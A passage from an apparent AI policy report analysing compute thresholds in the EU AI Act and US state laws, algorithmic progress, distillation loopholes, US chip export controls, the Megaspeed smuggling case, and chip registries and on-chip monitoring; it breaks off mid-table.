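Training compute indicates roughly how capable a model is overall, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Particular skills improve less predictably. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero at arithmetic when trained with less than about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and performance jumped at about that level. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady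 improvement. But an attack on a network either succeeds or fails, so regulators have to care about all-or-nothing results.

### How to estimate training compute

For the most common kind of large language model, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads in training. If it reads the same text twice, those tokens count twice. The 6 comes from how training works. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

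Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

A model trained with more than three times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations can still be at only about a third of California's threshold of $10^{26}$. Such a model brings extra duties in the EU but falls outside California's law on frontier models.

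Another method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, training the model above takes about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose either method.

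Both leave some room for argument. The formula assumes that every token passes through every parameter, but many models use only some of their parameters at a time. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would drop to $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, below the EU line. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a training run that used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the line.

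*The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for which compute counts toward a threshold, and most published estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and generating private artificial data to train on. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for testing the model and for experiments that only taught the engineers something.

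Training-compute thresholds rely on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check them.

### The thresholds in force

One of the EU's two thresholds is $10^{23}$ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its developer has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

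A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be months before the model exists.

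A developer that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with the notice. It bears the burden of proof, and its evidence can include test scores, forecasts from smaller models and details of the model's design. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risks. Filing the arguments does not suspend the duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must give the developer a draft of the decision, access to the file and a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

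In a rebuttal, the developer usually argues that its model does not match the most advanced models of the day. But a model can fall behind others without becoming less dangerous. Suppose a model could help a novice make a virus, and a year later the leading models could do far more. Its developer could truthfully say that the model was no longer among the most advanced, even though it could still help a novice make a virus.

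The same comparison limits the Commission when it uses its legal power to designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors the Commission must weigh, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission gave further work on the designation criteria low priority in February 2026.

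California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Of these, only "large frontier developers" must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is in this group if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act also combines a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and both laws put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Both take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three sets a maximum model size.

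The $10^{26}$ threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It also covered large computing clusters, defined as those capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second with fast enough networking. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform $10^{26}$ operations.

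### Scrutiny, prohibition and the veto of SB 1047

Every threshold described so far triggers scrutiny and further obligations, but a developer that crosses one may still train and release its model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends this approach. It proposes using compute to identify the models that deserve closer review, and basing the developer's obligations on the results of that review. A threshold can also prohibit training, as in the possible international regime that Barnett (2026) analyzes in *The Closing Window*, where states ban all training above a set amount of compute.

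The distinction matters because wrongly covering a harmless model does much more damage under a ban than under a scrutiny threshold. In the earlier example with 100 models above a line, a ban blocked 95 harmless ones, for a total loss of $95L$. If reporting and testing cost a developer a hundredth as much as losing the model, the total for the same 95 models under a scrutiny threshold would be $0.95L$. But the threshold would stop the 5 dangerous models only if the scrutiny found them and someone then acted. A regulator can therefore use a crude line to require notification, even if the same line would be hard to defend as a ban.

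The regime in *The Closing Window* restricts some research as well as training, because a ban also pushes developers to get more out of each FLOP.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have fallen between these two types. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers could still have trained such models, but they would have needed the ability to shut them down completely and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

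Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also said the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks.

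These complaints are about under-inclusion and over-inclusion, and they have different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to cover some of them too. It is a reason to drop the rule for large models only if the rule would make people less careful, which is possible but which the veto message did not show. The complaint about basic tasks is stronger against SB 1047 than it would be against a reporting law, because strict duties on a harmless use are a greater burden than paperwork.

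In the same month, Newsom commissioned the California report on frontier policy, in which Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to decide what a threshold is for before choosing one, and to keep the option of replacing the metric as well as the number. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed. But it pairs that threshold with the developer's revenue instead of the model's cost, and it requires disclosure instead of restricting release. Newsom evidently accepted the compute threshold once crossing it had milder consequences.

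### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the factor is $r$, a model that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP today will need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{r^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. At 3 times a year, three years divide the requirement by 27, and at 10 times a year they divide it by 1,000. The table also includes an older and slower estimate from *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, under which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Its last column gives the time until the same ability takes only $10^{23}$ FLOP, the line above which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose at all.

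| Rate of algorithmic progress | Compute needed after three years | Time to reach $10^{23}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every nine months | $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 5.0 years |
| 3 times a year | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times a year | $10^{22}$ | 2.0 years |
| 60 times a year | $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.1 years |

After three years at the 3-fold rate, 1,000 H100 chips could train such a model in about nine days. At the 10-fold rate, eight chips in a single server could do it in about a month. At the 60-fold rate, one chip could do it in about a day, which is implausible enough to be a good reason not to extend that rate for three years. The estimates probably vary so widely partly because researchers differ on what counts as algorithmic progress, such as better data or better training after the main run. Even the slowest rate in the table would divide the compute requirement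 by 16 in three years.

The largest training runs keep growing. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer special. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were set to cross the EU's threshold within months.

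These two trends call for opposite corrections. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs. If the threshold starts at $10^{25}$ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the largest training runs quadruple in size each year, then after two years the threshold should be about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the first purpose and $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for the second, a 144-fold difference.

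People who want to raise the EU threshold can cite the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They can also argue that society adapts. Once defenders have used a model to fix the flaws it can find, the same hacking ability does less damage. This argument is more convincing for software than for biology, because vaccines and better ventilation systems take much longer to put in place than software patches. Barnett, who is concerned with a fixed level of catastrophic danger, concludes instead that a threshold would have to be lowered.

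### More ability from less counted compute

Algorithmic progress lowers the training compute that every developer needs to reach a given capability. Inference scaling, distillation and fine-tuning let a particular developer or user get more capability than would be expected from the compute counted for a model.

Inference scaling means letting a finished model work for longer on each problem. Models that reason step by step before answering often do better with more time, but a training threshold doesn't count the extra computing because it happens after training. The amount of extra computing can be small. In AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, a typical successful attack cost $168. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters, which an authority could monitor anyway. The AISI result makes the need for large clusters look doubtful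 for hacking, at least once someone has trained a model this capable.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can pass on much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The EU's counting rules handle it only in part. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is

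$$\underbrace{2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12}}_{\text{generating the data}} + \underbrace{6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12}}_{\text{training on it}} = 9.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is less than a tenth of the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that went into the larger model. If the generated text is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it is also excluded, leaving $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

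Counting the larger model's compute would close this gap, but it would also put a tiny email summarizer trained on a frontier model's outputs in the top category. The small model's developer may also not know how much compute the large one took to train. Testing the small model's capabilities would classify it more accurately than either way of counting compute, provided somebody has a reason to test it.

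The EU counts fine-tuning compute differently depending on who does the fine-tuning. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the EU adds the compute to the model's total, so a model trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP passes the $10^{25}$ threshold if fine-tuning uses more than $2 \times 10^{24}$. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in this example. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, whatever the original training compute.

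The Commission reasons that a modification this large probably changes the model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule protects the many small companies that adapt an existing model to their own customers. But it uses the size of a change as a proxy for its importance, and this is often a poor proxy for safety. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the person who does it takes on no legal duties under the one-third rule.

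### Revising the number

The most obvious fix is to update the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art (AI Act Service Desk). The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself. Ansari reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended moving the threshold to $10^{26}$ and reviewing it periodically.

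The Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. In April the Commission had not committed to a change. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has $10^{25}$, and that threshold was in place when the Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on August 2.

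France and Germany wanted the higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. That concern is legitimate, but it is unrelated to whether models trained with between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP are safe. Such requests are another reason to write a threshold's purpose into the law, because otherwise a government can present a favor to industry as a technical update.

A formula that adjusts the threshold automatically would resist lobbying and end the delays, but legislators would first have to choose a rate. If they lowered a $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold to match one year of algorithmic progress, the estimates in *The Closing Window* would put the new threshold between $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Frequent changes also make the rules less predictable. A training run planned to stay below the threshold could end up above it before the run ends, unless the new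 threshold applies only to runs that start later.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. An update takes effect only if the legislature acts on the advice. This keeps the compute threshold stable, but an outdated threshold can stay in force until legislators change it.

### Adding capability tests

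Revising the threshold still leaves compute as the only measure. If compute serves only as a first filter before capability tests, as Weil and colleagues recommend, the threshold can be fairly inaccurate without doing much harm. If it is too low, harmless models are tested and then left unrestricted. A regulator can therefore set the threshold low on purpose to miss fewer dangerous models.

A dangerous model can still pass the tests, and its developer can then cite the result as evidence of safety. A model below the compute threshold also goes untested unless something else prompts a test, such as a high score on a public benchmark, a large number of users, or evidence that the developer trained it on a frontier model's outputs. An authority can test any open-weight model without the developer's help by downloading the weights, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model can download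 them too.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The remaining fix is to change what the threshold measures, so that a law applies to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, whatever the size of its models. A company could not escape such a rule by distilling a large model into a small one, splitting a training run in two, or shifting its computing from training to inference. Progress in algorithms would not erode the threshold in the same way, because a company that needs less compute for one model usually uses what it saves on the next. The rule would also suit risks that arise more from a company's conduct than from any single model, such as poor security around its weights or careless use of unreleased models by its own staff.

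Revenue is a weaker test than spending because it could miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trains very capable models but sells nothing, and it could cover a large retailer that does no AI research. Research spending is a closer measure of AI development, but companies have some freedom in how they label it, so the law would need its own accounting definition and a rule for combining affiliates' spending.

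The state laws don't go this far. Their revenue test applies on top of the compute test, so a developer has to meet both before the heaviest duties apply. This spares small developers of large models from those duties, but it doesn't extend the laws to large developers whose models all fall below the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue that kept every model just under $10^{26}$ operations would be outside all of SB 53's duties for frontier developers. To make up for the compute threshold becoming outdated, a legislature would have to make meeting either test enough.

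Even a company-based rule would miss small developers. At the 10-fold rate of progress, a group with one server could, three years from now, train a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today, without reaching the spending or compute threshold. The rule rests on the assumption that dangerous models come from rich developers. This is reasonable for new abilities, because the leading companies usually reach them first, but it becomes steadily less so once an ability is a few years old. Lowering the spending threshold far enough to cover the small group would also cover thousands of ordinary software firms.

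## Controls on AI chips and data centers

A training threshold relies on developers to report their own training runs. Controls on AI chips depend less on their honesty, because a company without enough chips cannot train a large model. Governments can restrict chip sales and monitor data centers, the buildings where thousands of chips run together.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

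Anyone can copy a model's weights, but a laboratory without a chip can't use one unless its owner cooperates. According to Ansari, besides being easy to count, compute is controllable because it is detectable (training needs buildings and a great deal of electricity) and excludable (governments can block sales).

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that very few companies can make these chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the step that packages them with memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. US law applies to such companies through the foreign direct product rule, which can require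 an American license for a product made abroad with American technology.

Controls on new sales don't cover chips that people already own. People can use the same chip to design a drug or to help plan an attack, so a government has to decide which sales to restrict.

### Four ways to aim a chip control

A seller can apply a country-based control without knowing much about the buyer. Such a control restricts some buyers it doesn't need to, such as the university hospital described earlier, and misses others that it should cover because chips and companies cross borders. A company in a restricted country can buy chips through an intermediary elsewhere, or rent them in a foreign data center without importing any.

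**By performance.** US rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 handling 16-bit numbers,

$$\text{TPP} \approx 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800,$$

more than three times the main US limit of 4,800. The measure is objective, but manufacturers can design around it. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. When the US dropped the connection test in 2023, the limit also caught the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia made a slightly slower card for China. A performance limit also misses buyers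 who combine many weaker chips.

The US restricts specific buyers through its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods. A listing can follow evidence about a particular organization, but it covers an entire large university even if only one department's work prompted it. The list also misses new companies and middlemen. Listed buyers can still get controlled goods, as the procurement records behind *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) illustrate.

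A government can restrict chip sales by end use, forbidding those for military or weapons work and allowing the rest. In principle this is the narrowest of the four approaches, but it is the hardest to enforce because a buyer can change what a chip is used for in seconds. Ansari notes that export controls rely on somebody being able to check the use and the user after a sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute. The controls do not provide these abilities.

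Combining the criteria can reduce over-inclusion. A rule that covers only fast chips going to listed buyers in certain countries stops far fewer harmless sales than a rule based on any one of those tests. But a smuggler can evade the combined rule by defeating just one test.

### US export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the first broad chip rule on October 7, 2022. Exporters needed a license to send chips above a performance limit to China, which BIS would normally refuse. On October 17, 2023, BIS issued a rule that changed the performance test, extended the controls to dozens more countries, and covered companies headquartered in China even when the chips were delivered elsewhere.

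On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the license requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would almost certainly be refused licenses. Each country in the middle tier had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved companies could exceed it. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count toward the cap.

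The rule moved US policy a long way toward a blanket restriction. Supporters argued that chips barred from China could still get there through almost any other country. Critics objected that the rule put allies such as Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier, with no evidence that either was diverting chips. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

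U.S. policy on direct sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government began to require licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. That summer it agreed to grant the licenses in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

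BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales volume. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 exceeds the limit at about 36,000. The case-by-case policy was still in place in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

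Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8. Lawmakers had not yet voted on that text when Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, described its three chip measures:

- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips.
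- Businesses would have to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the legislation would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The B200, a Blackwell chip, already falls outside the lenient review, so banning it would mainly prevent the administration from easing its restrictions later. The license requirement for remote access would change more, because it would cover renting chips, which a rule about shipments does not.

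### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a data-center company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. American prosecutors allege that smugglers sent restricted chips to China for customers including Megaspeed.

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on November 16, gives the official chronology. The U.S. Department of Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead.

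In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who had worked for the American server maker Super Micro Computer. On December 8 a revised indictment added Shuwei Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao used front companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the other two are fugitives. No court has yet tested the evidence against any of the three.

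Nvidia's account has shifted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, December 1, 2026). After about eleven hours of questions, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026), and the defense became that Nvidia had not known. A senior House Republican said that Huang had "recanted" (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026), though admitting that some chips reached China is different from admitting that Megaspeed sent them.

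Export controls depend on sellers to vet their customers, so it matters what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and when. Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers that US authorities had asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If so, Nvidia had some warning roughly six months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A records request is a good reason to look closely at a customer, even though it is not an accusation.

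There were three kinds of check, and each had a weakness. The seller vetted buyers but earned money from every sale. The on-site inspection came months after the criminal investigation began, and prosecutors say the conspirators fooled US inspectors with dummy servers after the real ones had left for China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The investigation can lead to punishment for the people responsible, but it doesn't bring the chips back.

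The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from the under secretary in charge of BIS, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Handing a serious case to criminal prosecutors is normal, and the new indictment shows that this one went forward. But if a company under scrutiny can reach investigators through their boss, the agency should at least keep a record of the contact that Congress can inspect.

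### Penalties and the scale of smuggling

The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also say that Commerce's monetary penalties across all export cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they give no dollar amounts or dates for the comparison. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so if the departments are comparing totals, the new total must be at least $5.4 billion. If they are comparing averages or selected years, the new total could be much less.

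The largest civil fine for an export violation is normally twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of 30% on chips worth $V$ and, if caught, loses $2V$. With a probability $q$ of being caught, smuggling loses money on average when

$$2qV > 0.3(1-q)V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 13\%.$$

This detection rate looks achievable, but the calculation holds only if the smuggler pays the penalty. A fugitive may pay nothing, and a front company may have no assets to seize. Prison is also a much weaker deterrent for people beyond the reach of American courts.

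BIS has few resources for the size of the trade it regulates. Congress gave it $191 million for all its work in fiscal year 2024. Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, puts the alleged conspiracy involving Megaspeed at $2.5 billion, about thirteen times that budget.

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain because smugglers hide their activity. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Megaspeed case offers a rough comparison. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, then $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. If even a third of those reached China,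 this scheme alone would account for about twice the low estimate, although it may have run for more than a year. The low estimate therefore looks too low if the charges are true.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is a database that records each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as governments register cars. Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If an owner has moved 5% of its chips and an inspector checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

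$$1 - 0.95^{n},$$

which reaches 95% with only 59 chips. But the inspector must be able to tell a real chip from a fake, and the alleged dummy servers show why a serial number on a case is not enough. A secure registry would have each chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

The same key allows a location check from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes $t$ seconds must come from within

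$$d \le \frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times t}{2}.$$

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be less than 600 kilometers away, so it can't be in China. An owner can delay the signal to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's key or having someone nearby answer for it. The method locates the chip only to a region, so it doesn't identify whose building the chip is in or who is using it over the internet.

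Location checks could be ready sooner than controls that require new chip designs. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in. This would help honest data center operators find stolen chips. To catch dishonest owners, the check would have to be compulsory, and a chip that stopped responding would have to trigger an inspection or lose some function.

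A registry is risky because anyone who held or stole it would learn where every company and government keeps its most valuable computers. Location data accurate to within hundreds of kilometers reveals much less but is still enough to show that a chip has left the country it was sold to.

### Monitoring and limits built into chips

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing. Ansari rates the readiness of several ways to find out:

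| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Available now | Misses chips that companies own and run themselves |
| Power monitoring | Available now for finding large clusters | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that classifies workloads | Available now where operators cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against evasion |
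| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | One provider cannot see what a customer does with another |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but most of their flags could still be false if undeclared training is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 training runs and 49.5 of the 990 other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. A flag can therefore justify asking a customer for an explanation, but not shutting the customer down.

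On-chip limits would go further by stopping a chip that exceeds its permission. Ansari compares three designs. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block counts down an allowance and disables essential circuits when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The redundancy makes the blocks hard to defeat all at once, but every block is physically exposed.

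Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it inspects everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but the guard processor is a single point of failure and might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in the H100. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were built for debugging and software can access them.

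Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough of the chips in use. A program that started today would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it easier to leave the feature out.

The most serious objection is about security. If a government can switch off chips remotely, an attacker who got hold of the keys could disable hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers would exploit them. This argument is strong against remote shutdown but weaker against a location check, which doesn't require the ability to disable a chip.

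Foreign buyers also worry about another government holding the keys to shut down their chips, because it could use them to win a trade dispute as well as to prevent a dangerous training run. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Such fears reduce sales and give other countries a reason to build their own chips, which would weaken the concentration of chip production that makes controls possible. Requiring keys from more than one government would limit unilateral misuse, but it would also let any one of them block a legitimate shutdown.

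Privacy depends on how much the mechanism records. A count of operations reveals roughly how large a training run was, but a guard processor that inspects all traffic could expose a company's data and model. Ansari argues that governance hardware should show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but does not have to be tamper-proof. Such hardware is easier to build, but someone must be allowed in to inspect it.

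### Three tasks for controlling all large computing

Export controls are meant to keep chips from certain buyers, but an international limit on AI development would need to account for every chip that could be used to break it, including those in the countries that set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

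To keep monitored chips compliant, inspectors would gather them in known facilities, watch them with cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some declared workloads to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think this approach would work even for small amounts of compute because it checks each chip separately, but it would cost more as the number of sites grew.

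An authority would track each new chip from the factory through packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. This is feasible because there are few manufacturers, and the authority could halt production at any factory it could not track. Diversion of the kind alleged in the Megaspeed case is a failure of this tracking and adds to the number of hidden chips.

Their conclusions are about technical feasibility and do not cover law, commerce, sovereignty, or how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, which could matter if dangerous training came to need less compute.

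To show how much is already known about existing chips, they use data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other smaller or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | 15% |

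The last row overlaps with the others. Epoch AI looked only for very large facilities and used public sources, so the 85% of chips it did not locate should not all be counted as hidden. A government could order the known owners to declare their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A real one would almost certainly be far smaller, since a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

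### Why small facilities are the hardest to find

Large data centers give themselves away through their cooling equipment and their demand for power. Both signs fade as the facility shrinks. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with the time each facility would need to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold, if its chips ran at half their peak speed:

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time for $10^{25}$ FLOP | How visible it is |
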